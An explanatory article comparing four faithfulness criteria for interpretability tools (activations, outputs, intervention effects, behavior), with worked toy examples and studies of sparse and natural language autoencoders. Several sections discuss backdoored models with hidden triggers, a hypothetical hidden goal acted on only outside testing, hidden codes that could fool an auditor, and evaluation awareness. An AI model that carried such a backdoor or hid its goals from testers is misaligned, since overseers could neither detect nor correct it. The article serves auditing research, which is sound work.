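# Choosing what an interpretability tool must be faithful to: activations, outputs, intervention effects or behavior

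## Four ways to check a tool against the model it describes

Interpretability is the study of what information AI models hold while they work and how they turn it into an answer. Its tools produce descriptions of the model. One tool may break a model's internal state into a handful of labelled parts, while another describes it in a paragraph of English. Developers want these descriptions partly for safety, because a model could have a misaligned goal, meaning one its developers did not intend, without showing it in its answers. For that purpose, a description has to be *faithful*, or true to what the model does. Researchers use four main tests of faithfulness, and the same tool can pass one and fail another.

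### What the tools describe

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every position, it computes a probability for each token that might come next, which is called next-token prediction. A chatbot writes its replies by repeating this step, one token at a time.

A language model turns text into probabilities for the next token by passing lists of numbers through a stack of layers. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, compares these numbers to neural activity in a brain. At each layer and each token position, the model computes one list, called the *activation*, which is usually hundreds or thousands of numbers long. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that in the standard design, each layer reads the activation from the layer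 below, computes something from it and adds the result back in. An activation is a running total of everything the layers have written so far, and the final layer's activation determines the probabilities for the next token.

An exact description of an activation would be its full list of numbers, which nobody can read, so any readable description has to compress it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, might use 64 of them. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses only a few short paragraphs. One language model describes the activation in words, and a second rebuilds the activation from those words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that its NLAs recovered 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations of three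 Claude models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that an interpretation is an approximation, so it "by definition loses information", and on some inputs it will depart from the model's real reasoning. They proposed that researchers ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, instead of whether it is faithful. The four tests differ in which losses they treat as important.

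### Faithful is not the same as convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg also separated faithfulness from *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation sounds to people. They imagined a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's actual reasoning. A persuasive but false explanation may be the worst thing to give that judge. People's ratings of explanations measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, because a person who understood the model well enough to check an explanation would not have needed one.

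When a tool writes fluent English, it is easy to overlook the gap between its description and the model. Nobody can observe the model's decision process directly to compare the two, so researchers use proxy measures of faithfulness. These measures rest on different assumptions and can give different results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, treats this problem as unsolved.

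### Rebuilding the activation

A toy model illustrates the differences. Its activation has two numbers, h1 and h2, and its output is 5 times h2. The model does not use h1, but in all the test data h1 happens to be 10 times h2. A typical activation is (10, 1), which gives an output of 5. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that (−10, −1) is equally common, so the average activation is (0, 0).

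Under the *activation criterion*, a tool is faithful if one can rebuild the model's activations from its description. Write h for the true activation and ĥ for the rebuilt one. The squared reconstruction error is the sum of the squared differences between their entries:

error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

The raw error means little without a scale, so researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

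FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 1 is perfect, and an FVE of 0 means the tool does no better than always answering with the average.

Tool A keeps h1 and drops h2, so it returns (10, 0) in place of (10, 1). Its squared error is 1 and the squared length of the activation is 10² + 1² = 101, so its FVE is 1 − 1/101, or 99%. But the model uses only h2, so substituting (10, 0) changes the output from 5 to 0. Tool B keeps h2 and shrinks h1 by 30%, returning (7, 1). Its squared error is 9 and its FVE is 91%, so it ranks below Tool A on the activation criterion, even though it leaves the output at 5.

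Real activations can be just as lopsided. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that 70 to 99.9% of the variation in the middle layers of ten language models lay along a single direction, because of a few enormous values. Their SAEs for one of these models, Qwen-2.5-7B, explained 99.96% of the total variation but missed 33% of the variation in all the other directions. They then trained new SAEs with the dominant direction removed, and added it back afterwards. In the models where that direction dominated, the new reconstructions damaged the model's predictions up to 44% less, so some of the variation missed by the original SAEs had mattered to those predictions.

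### Preserving the output

The *output criterion* tests for that damage directly. A tool is faithful if replacing the original activation with the tool's version preserves the model's predictions. The experimenter runs the model up to some layer, swaps in the rebuilt activation, and then runs the remaining layers.

There are two common ways to score the result. One uses the model's loss, L, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A surprised model has a high loss. The score is the change:

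ΔL = L(with the rebuilt activation) − L(original)

The other is the KL divergence, which compares the full set of probabilities before the swap, p, with the set after it, q:

KL(p‖q) = sum over all tokens t of p(t) × ln( p(t) / q(t) )

It is measured in nats and is zero only when the two sets are identical. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, proposed training SAEs to keep this number small. They worried that an SAE trained only for reconstruction may learn more about the structure of the dataset than about the network's computation.

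Suppose the toy model chooses between two tokens, "yes" and "no", and its output is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". An output of 5 then means a 99.3% probability of "yes", and an output of 0 means even odds. Swapping in Tool A's activation gives a KL divergence of 0.65 nats, and swapping in Tool B's gives zero.

The two scores can disagree. If the text continues with "yes", Tool A raises the loss from 0.01 to 0.69. If it continues with "no", Tool A *lowers* the loss from 5.01 to 0.69, because the original model's prediction was confidently wrong and Tool A gives even odds. The KL divergence is 0.65 in both cases, because it measures distance from the original model regardless of the text. A real tool has also lowered the loss. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) swapped rebuilt activations into a small Llama model and saw its loss fall by 0.20, while two competing methods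 raised it by about 0.1. Their method uses the true next token to choose which layer to rebuild, which is information the model doesn't have. Even when the loss falls, the predictions have changed, and a tool meant to describe the original model should not change them.

Activation and output scores can also rank real tools in opposite orders. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) compared several tools that describe different language models with one set of features. On Llama-3.2, a tool called USAE had a better FVE than a crosscoder (0.743 against 0.690) but a worse KL divergence (0.712 against 0.570). The same reversal appeared on Qwen3. On the other two models in the study, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3, USAE scored better on both measures.

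### Predicting the effect of a change

A tool can pass both of these tests and still be wrong about how the model works. Tool C is the rule that the output is h1 divided by 2, but h1 is not what causes the output. The rule still gives the right output for every test input, including 5 for the activation (10, 1), so its KL divergence is 0. In this data h2 is always a tenth of h1, so h1 alone is enough to reconstruct the pair exactly, and the FVE is 1.

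Testing whether an internal feature contributes to an answer requires an intervention, which means changing one thing inside the model, letting the rest of the computation run, and watching the output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) illustrates this with an experiment that Lindsey and colleagues ran on Claude Haiku 3.5. They asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for Texas seemed to become active before the model answered "Austin". When the experimenters suppressed that feature and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had played no part in producing the answer, the swap would not have changed the answer in this way.

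Under the *intervention criterion*, a tool is faithful if it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes parts of the model. Barez and colleagues express this as a difference between two effects. Let M be a number that measures the behavior of interest, x an input, and S the part that the experimenter changes. The actual effect is

s(S, x) = M(original run) − M(run with S changed)

and if the tool's predicted effect is a(S, x), the error is the average of |a(S, x) − s(S, x)| over the inputs.

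In the toy model, M is the output. If we set h1 to 0 and leave h2 at 1, Tool C predicts that the output drops from 5 to 0, an effect of 5, but the model still outputs 5, an effect of 0. If we set h2 to 0 instead, Tool C predicts no effect, but the output drops by 5.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* why no amount of ordinary test data would have caught this. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of evidence. The first rung is observing which things occur together, the second is intervening to see what a change affects, and the third is establishing what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Evidence from a lower rung does not support claims on a higher one. They give the analogy of two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can only be told apart with a magnet.

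Tool C's error occurs at the activation (0, 1), which the experimenter created and which never occurs in the data. Whether this error matters depends on what the tool is for. Someone who only wants to predict the model's answers on familiar inputs can rely on Tool C, but someone who wants to repair the model would use it and change the wrong number.

### Predicting what the model will do

Forecasting is the basis of the remaining test. Under the *behavior criterion*, a tool is faithful if it helps someone predict or explain what the model does on new inputs. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned the idea into a measurement. An observer sees a model's answer to one question and has to guess its answer to a slightly different one, first without an explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation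 delivers:

gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers go from 80% to 86% correct, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. The explanations in this study were the models' own accounts of their answers, but the same measure works for a tool that reads activations. The observers were other language models, and the gain ranged from 11% to 37% across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions.

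Some of those explanations were plausible but badly misleading. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it kept going and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to keep going and explained that, with equal numbers, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, the model chose to swerve into the men. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction.

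Jacovi and Goldberg warned against judging an explanation's faithfulness by how much it helps users. Their imaginary system highlights random words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would do better at their task with this system because the sensible-looking highlights come with the right answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Predicting the model's answers on new inputs is a stricter task than judging whether one answer is correct, but it does not remove the problem, since Tool C would get a perfect score on ordinary inputs.

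### A number that stays at zero

The toy model now has a third number, h3, which is 0 in all the test data. A rare trigger in the input sets h3 to 1, which lowers the output by 20. The full rule for the output is 5 times h2 minus 20 times h3.

Tool D describes h1 and h2 perfectly, represents the output as 5 times h2, and leaves out h3. On the test data, its reconstruction is exact and the output is unchanged. It also predicts the effect of every change to h1 or h2. Patching, in which an experimenter copies activations from one run of the model into another, would not reveal the omission either, because h3 is 0 in every run on the test data. When the trigger is present, Tool D predicts 5, but the model gives −15.

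| Tool and what it keeps | FVE on test data | Output (model: 5) | Drop if h1 is set to 0 (model: 0) | Drop if h2 is set to 0 (model: 5) | Output after the trigger (model: −15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: h1 only, with h2 taken as 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: 70% of h1, all of h2 | 0.91 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| C: h1 only, with output = h1 / 2 | 1.00 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| D: h1 and h2, without h3 | 1.00 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

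A larger test set might not help. If one test input in a million contained the trigger, Tool D's FVE would fall by about one part in a hundred million, which is too little to notice. An investigator who set h3 to 1 by hand would see the output fall by 20, but in a real model they would first have to pick the right number, or combination of numbers, out of thousands without any clue from the data. Under the behavior criterion, Tool D must predict the output correctly on triggered inputs too, but a test can only fail it on those grounds if the test includes such an input.

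Researchers build real models of this kind on purpose, and they usually call the hidden rule a *backdoor*. In the worked example of *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a small model learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. Training on some poisoned examples also teaches it to agree with whatever the user suggested if the prompt begins with the phrase "Quartz ledger:". Without the phrase, a well-hidden backdoor leaves accuracy unchanged at about 88%, and a tester could find the phrase only by guessing it. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) reports on 75 models with a planted trigger. On 1,000 ordinary prompts each, 59 of them never produced the hidden response, and none produced it more than five times.

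A hidden goal could follow the same pattern. A model might behave well throughout testing and act on its own aim only when it meets a real opportunity, which would be the trigger. Barez and colleagues give this as a reason to look inside models, since behavioral tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent. A real hidden goal may be easier to detect than h3 in the toy case. Because h3 is exactly zero until the trigger comes, activations from the test data contain no trace of it, whereas a real model might represent its hidden goal in ordinary conversations without acting on it. Before the trigger, the only evidence of h3 is the −20 in the model's weights, the fixed numbers that training produces.

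## The case for matching activations

An investigator searching a model's activations for traces of an unknown goal can't say in advance what those traces would look like. The activation criterion is attractive here because it doesn't require a guess. A tool that must reconstruct the whole activation loses FVE for whatever it leaves out, even if nobody thought to look for it.

Most other ways of reading activations require researchers to choose a question first. A probe, for instance, is a small classifier that reads one chosen property from an activation, such as whether the text is in French. To train it, researchers need examples for which they already know the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that language models trained to answer questions about activations also need such examples. Researchers can't label examples of a goal they haven't discovered. To measure reconstruction,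 they need only the model and some text, because the correct answer is the activation itself. They can do this for any text, including conversations that no person has read.

Asking the model directly takes less effort, but it relies on the model answering honestly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an NLA may give a true account even when the model would have lied, because training rewards the NLA for conveying what is in the activation.

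### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE learns a long list of directions, usually many more than there are numbers in an activation. Each direction is a *feature*. For a given activation h, the SAE assigns every feature a strength, which is zero for most of them and never negative, and adds up the result:

ĥ = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Here d₁ to dₘ are the directions, a₁ to aₘ are their strengths, and b is a fixed starting point. In the classic version, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

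loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes active features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) proposed a variant that keeps only the k strongest features for each activation, which makes the penalty unnecessary.

Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the activation as 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. Both are exact, but the penalty is 7λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favors the single feature. If activations that point this way come mostly from texts about Texas, the SAE has learned a feature for Texas without anyone specifying that concept in advance. Researchers expect this to work because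 of the *superposition hypothesis*, which holds that a model represents more concepts than an activation has numbers, so the concepts overlap.

A person or another model has to label each SAE feature, for example as "Texas", by reading the passages where it is most active. As Šekrst and Geld note, features that nobody could interpret would meet the training objective just as well. Researchers check a label by testing how well it predicts where the feature will be active in new text, but a label for something that merely occurs alongside the feature can pass that test. An NLA needs no separate labelling step, because the reconstruction score applies to the English text itself.

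### How a natural language autoencoder learns to describe activations

Both language models in an NLA are modified copies of the target model, the model under study. One of them, the *verbalizer*, writes the descriptions. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains one placeholder token. A language model normally converts each token into a list of numbers before the first layer, but the researchers replace the placeholder's numbers with the activation, suitably scaled. The verbalizer then writes four or five short snippets.

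The other copy, the *reconstructor*, keeps only the target model's layers up to the one under study. It receives the description but not the original text or activation, and a final linear step converts its activation at the last token into the estimate ĥ. For the three Claude models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose to study a layer about two-thirds of the way up.

Plain copies of the target model can't serve as the verbalizer and reconstructor. The verbalizer had not been trained to read an activation in place of a word, and at first it wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore began with supervised training on example summaries. To create these, they cut off texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 which features of the text a language model would be using to predict the next token. They trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor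 to do the reverse. This stage typically brought the FVE to about 0.3 to 0.4.

The summaries are guesses about what a model might be "thinking", written by a different model that has read the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt suggests the kind of answer they want and that the guesses introduce unknown biases.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. The reward for a description is the negative squared error of the activation rebuilt from it:

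reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation. If one leads to a reconstruction error of 0.3 and another to 0.5, training shifts the verbalizer toward the first. The reconstructor also learns from the new descriptions at each step, by ordinary regression. A penalty based on KL divergence keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it learned from the summaries.

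During this stage the FVE rose to its final 0.6 to 0.8, and each doubling of the number of training steps added about the same amount. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a test, on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, of how much the verbalizer's final text echoes the summaries it was trained on. The experimenters ended every summary with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed, and after supervised training the verbalizer reliably repeated it. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence from every description in fewer than 100 rounds, 12% of the total. When the experimenters instead expressed a love of Carthage in the summaries, only 2 of 1,000 descriptions still mentioned Carthage at the end, and neither expressed affection for it. The likely reason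 is that descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, so words that didn't help the reconstructor wasted space.

Starting from deliberately false summaries did more lasting harm. The finished NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for the normal one, but Claude Opus 4.8, acting as judge, rated only 0.7% of its claims as plausible, against 7.6% for the normal NLA. Reinforcement learning removed text that was useless for reconstruction, but much of the false text evidently helped reconstruction, or at least didn't hurt it enough to be removed.

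### What improves along with reconstruction

A high FVE would matter little if the descriptions were uninformative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran five tests in which they could anticipate what an activation should contain. One checked whether the descriptions revealed user traits, such as gender or occupation, that the context implied. In another, the model read about 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square always marked the right option or always marked a wrong one, and the description had to reveal which. Scores on all five tests rose with FVE for all three Claude models.

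Some of the gains were small. On a classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. That NLA also had the lowest FVE of the three throughout, yet it scored best on four of the five tests. The target models differ, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that FVE is a poor way to rank NLAs built for different models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also concede that a language model that read the original text would probably have scored well on all five tests.

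Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for information that is harder to get from the text alone. They gave the open model Qwen3-8B blog posts, book excerpts and essays, and asked it for the blogger's age group, the period of the book or the essayist's native language. They then asked the same questions but replaced each document with NLA descriptions of the model's own activations at four to eight random points in it. Across 32 ways of wording the question, Qwen3-8B was almost always more accurate with the descriptions than with the document.

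The verbalizer never sees the document, so whatever it gets right about an individual author must come from the activations. The activations contained information that the model did not use when asked. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the documents alone, so an NLA would have little to add on the same test for a stronger model.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) covers twelve models trained to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. The verbalizers were trained only on the original models, before the secret training, but they still named the word at 14% to 27% of token positions.

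These models drop hints, so a verbalizer might work out the secret word from those, as a human player would. Bazzani and Mossing's results count against that explanation. In their experiments with similar models, the secret word turned up far more often at the start of the model's reply, before the reply contained any hints, than anywhere else. Anthropic has applied the same idea to planted motives and to unspoken evaluation awareness, meaning a model's internal recognition that it is being tested.

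But better reconstruction does not always bring more information. Bazzani and Mossing tracked their test scores through 500 rounds of reinforcement learning, averaged over 12 training runs. Every score rose sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, detection of secret words mostly kept improving, but the scores for identifying a book's period and the method behind a mathematical answer declined, even as reconstruction improved. They suggest that with a limited number of words, the verbalizer drops information useful to an auditor to make room for information useful to the reconstructor.

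### Checking for a private code

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that the objective doesn't require a description to be readable or related to the activation's meaning. Because the verbalizer and reconstructor train together, they could develop a code in which, say, "harbor" stands for an algebra problem. The verbalizer could also copy the text the activation came from, which would help reconstruction without explaining anything. Something like the first problem occurred in early experiments without the supervised start, when some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE rose. The descriptions sometimes copy parts of the context, but they are shorter than the texts used in training and can't reproduce them whole.

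To look for codes in the finished NLAs, the researchers rewrote the descriptions and measured how well the reconstructor did with them. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, which would have broken any code that depended on exact wording or order. The FVE dropped only slightly, and the gap did not widen as training went on. Removing contradictory claims or condensing the description to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but those rewrites delete information, so the larger drop is not evidence of a code.

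The check is good evidence against codes in the phrasing. It is weaker against codes in the content, because a faithful French translation preserves a false claim, and the reconstructor may still be able to use it. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) produced codes in the content in a small artificial setting. The texts were templates with slots to fill, so the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard training runs, the reconstructor came to depend on some false wording.

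Dingeto exposed the codes by swapping in another reconstructor that had never seen that verbalizer's output. Changing a coded claim damaged the reconstruction 53% to 89% of the time with the original reconstructor, but only 8% to 23% of the time with the independent one. Changing a true claim had about the same effect with both. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrite the text in their published checks but keep the same reconstructor, so this swap would be a useful addition.

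Dingeto also examined a released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B. Its score held up under paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, which fits the view that real NLAs convey information through the ordinary meaning of their text. But the score depended mostly on the text's general gist and little on its specific claims.

This can happen because, as Šekrst and Geld point out, a description can contain enough information to *identify* an activation without correctly *describing* it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this in 40 conversations by comparing the reconstruction score of the true account of an activation with the scores of other accounts. In each conversation, the true account was compared with accounts of eight other activations, and it scored higher in all 320 comparisons. Against fluent accounts in which one, two or four claims had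 been made false, it scored higher only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that false or unsupported claims, known as confabulation, increased as reconstruction improved in three open models.

### English questions, Russian answers

The best-known practical success of NLAs involved a fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language when the prompt was entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read NLA descriptions along the transcripts and found that the model seemed to persistently represent the user as a non-native English speaker.

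In one transcript, the model replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. That word does not seem to explain the Russian, because the descriptions referred to Russian before it appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers then counted mentions of each language in the descriptions for five transcripts, each with a reply in a different language. The descriptions persistently mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the model began to use it. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the verbalizer was not just naming languages at random.

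The researchers suspected the training data because the belief appeared early and persisted with so little in the prompt to support it. Training on foreign-language prompts translated into English, with the responses left in the original language, would have taught the model to look for clues to the user's "real" language in English text. The researchers looked for such data and found it.

The investigators came up with the idea about training data themselves. The NLA's contribution was the observation that the model had settled on a language early and for no visible reason. They recommend using the tool this way, to generate hypotheses that other methods then confirm. They also say it is hard to imagine what question they could have asked a supervised tool to get the same observation. If they had asked whether the model took the user for a Russian, a "yes" might have been a plausible guess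 prompted by the question.

### Could a model have guessed the cause?

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, doubt that the tool was needed for this. Three of the four had also worked on the NLA study. The team took four case studies from that study and described each behavior without giving its cause. They then asked Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose training data predates the NLA study, ten times each for their five best hypotheses about the cause. Another model judged which hypothesis, if any, matched the published cause.

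| Behavior | Published cause | Opus 4.1: first guess right | Opus 4.1: in first three | Opus 4.5: first guess right | Opus 4.5: in first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers an English prompt in Russian | Translated prompts paired with untranslated responses in training | 9/10 | 10/10 | 3/10 | 6/10 |
| Ignores a calculator's wrong result without saying so | Had already worked out the answer and trusted it more | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
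| Completes a rhyming couplet | Had a rhyme word in mind before starting the second line | 2/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 | 10/10 |
| Keeps giving a wrong answer after reasoning its way to the right one | Had memorized the problem with a wrong answer | 10/10 | 10/10 | 6/10 | 10/10 |

In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least six times out of ten. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model will rarely need more than 10 to 100 guesses to get approximately the right explanation of an unexpected behavior. If they are right, hypotheses are easy to generate, and it is harder to tell which one is correct.

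This is a serious objection to the case studies as evidence for NLAs, but it does not show that the tool contributed nothing. Opus 4.5 ranked the right cause of the language switching first only three times in ten, and an investigator with its list would still have had to choose what to check. The early, persistent references to Russian gave a reason to check the training data before, say, looking for a misleading word in the prompt. How much effort that saved is unknown, because for these four cases neither study compared investigators who had the NLA descriptions with investigators who had only an account of the behavior.

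The guessing test also starts from a behavior that somebody has noticed. A model with a hidden goal might not have done anything odd yet, so there would be no behavior to describe or guess from. Karvonen and colleagues accept that generating hypotheses is valuable in some other work, such as scanning many transcripts for unusual descriptions or finding a quirk trained into a model. These exceptions are the cases that matter most for detecting misaligned goals.

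Scanning is the use of NLAs that takes the most compute. The verbalizer writes around 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging neighboring activations, so that one description covers a longer stretch of text. When Qwen3-8B had invented a result because a tool was broken, the descriptions revealed the invention more often as the averaging window grew, until the window extended past the invented passage. With secret words, every widening of the window made detection worse, because the word showed up mainly at one position and averaging diluted it. An auditor looking for an unknown goal would not know in advance whether it resembles the invented results or the secret words.

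## The case for preserving the model's outputs

Supporters of the output criterion argue that a model affects the world only through what it writes, so a description should use its limited space for the parts of the activation that later layers turn into output. They object that the activation criterion also gives a tool credit for preserving information the model may never use, such as an author's native language.

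A little calculus makes the disagreement precise. If a tool's version of an activation differs from the original by small amounts e₁, e₂ and so on, the output changes by approximately

g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + …

where each g is a slope, meaning the change in the output per unit change in that number. In the toy model, the slope is 0 for h1 and 5 for h2, which is why Tool B's larger error left the output alone and Tool A's smaller one did not. The squared error takes no account of the slopes.

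Braun and colleagues also argue that an SAE trained only to reconstruct activations may use many of its limited number of features for distinctions that don't affect the model's predictions. Making the SAE larger doesn't solve this, because an enormous one could store a separate feature for every activation in the data. Gao and colleagues similarly note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature at a time could reconstruct activations perfectly without explaining anything.

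### Loss recovered

Researchers often report the output criterion as a percentage called *loss recovered*. It compares the damage done by the tool with the damage done by setting every number in the activation to zero:

loss recovered = 1 − (L(with the tool) − L(original)) / (L(with zeros) − L(original))

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 12.0 when we replace its activations with zeros and to 2.2 when we replace them with the tool's reconstruction. The tool recovers 98% of the loss. It is very easy to get a high score on this measure, because zeros remove nearly everything the earlier layers have done, and even a poor reconstruction does far better.

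Gao and colleagues proposed comparing the damaged model with a weaker model instead. A language model's loss falls predictably as training compute increases, so one can estimate how much compute it would take to train a model with the same loss as the damaged one. In the example above, if each tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.2, the tool that recovers 98% would leave the model with the same loss as one trained with a tenth of the compute.

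In 2024, Gao and colleagues replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features. The autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the loss by the usual formula, but the modified GPT-4 had the same loss as a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute.

The conversion needs a reliable curve relating loss to compute, and it doesn't identify which abilities are missing. But it does show how much a tool can miss while still scoring 98%. In the example, all the abilities that the full model has and its weaker relative lacks account for a difference of 0.2 in average loss, so a tool could miss every one of them and still get that score.

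The damage also grows when an investigator inserts tools at several layers at once to trace a computation through the model. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured a loss of 3.55 with SAEs at three layers of Llama-3.1-8B and 7.83 with SAEs at seven.

### Errors of equal size

The size of a reconstruction error is not a good guide to the damage it does to the model's outputs. In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, Gurnee (2024) compared each SAE reconstruction in GPT-2 small with a random point at the same distance from the original activation. Over 2 million tokens, the SAE reconstructions produced a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as large as the random points did, depending on the layer, and increased the loss about 2 to 4 times as much.

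SAEs of this kind tend to return activations that are slightly too short. But shortening the original activation by the same amount had almost no effect, so the harm came from the direction of the error. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a random error, and many others did far more.

Gurnee suggested that the random errors might be unusually harmless. Suppose activations varied along only 500 of 1,000 directions, and the other 500 had little effect on the model's output. A random error would spread over all 1,000, so much of it would have little effect, whereas an SAE's error would fall where activations vary. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reran the test using random errors with the same pattern of variation as real activations. These errors generally produced KL divergences much closer to the SAE's, although the match depended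 on the layer.

The rerun undercuts the idea that SAEs are especially prone to dropping information the model's outputs depend on, but it supports the more basic argument for checking outputs. The two kinds of random error were the same length, so a reconstruction score would rate them the same, yet they did very different amounts of damage.

### Massive activations

A few enormous values, known as *massive activations*, can dominate an activation. Early layers produce them at certain token positions. They can be nearly the same whatever the text is about, and they seem to mark those positions for attention in later layers.

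An SAE that rebuilds one dominant direction gets a high fraction of variance explained (FVE), almost regardless of how well it rebuilds the others. If that direction accounts for 99% of the variance, and an SAE rebuilds it exactly but misses 20% of the rest, its FVE is 1 − 0.01 × 0.20, or 99.8%. This is how the Qwen SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained could score so well while missing a third of the variance in the other directions.

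Massive activations distort reconstruction scores, which supports the output criterion, but Delisle and Tan found that they also distort a common output measure. This measure ranks an SAE's features by how much the model's loss rises when each one is removed from the reconstruction. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 top-ranked features had no counterpart in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

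A feature can look important to the model because of how a particular SAE split up a direction. Suppose the SAE must reconstruct the activation (100, 0). It could use one feature with direction (1, 0) at strength 100. It could also use two features with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each at strength 62.5, because their sideways parts of 37.5 and −37.5 cancel. If a researcher removes one of the pair, the reconstruction becomes (50, −37.5), which is far from the original, and the loss jumps. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways part of each top feature, and the average rise in loss was 88 to 100% of the rise from removing the whole feature.

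Limiting only the number of active features in an SAE does not favor the single feature. The classic penalty on feature strengths does, since 62.5 + 62.5 is more than 100. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty for GPT-2, the share of top-50 features that recurred from one training run to another rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. Their other fix, training without the dominant direction, raised the share to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. Without one of these fixes, the features with the largest effect on the output may reflect the SAE rather than the model.

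### Training on the output

Braun and colleagues went further than testing SAEs on the output and trained them on it. Their *end-to-end* SAE has the same form as an ordinary one, but the KL divergence takes the place of the reconstruction error:

loss = KL divergence between the predictions before and after the swap + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ)

Training adjusts only the SAE, and the language model itself stays fixed.

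"Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning" compares ordinary and end-to-end SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 small. To limit the rise in loss to about 0.145, the ordinary SAE needed an average of 69.4 active features per token, and the end-to-end SAE needed 27.5. With the same number of active features, the end-to-end SAE raised the loss less than 45% as much. Measured by active features, more than half of what the ordinary SAE kept evidently wasn't needed for the predictions. The end-to-end SAE took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

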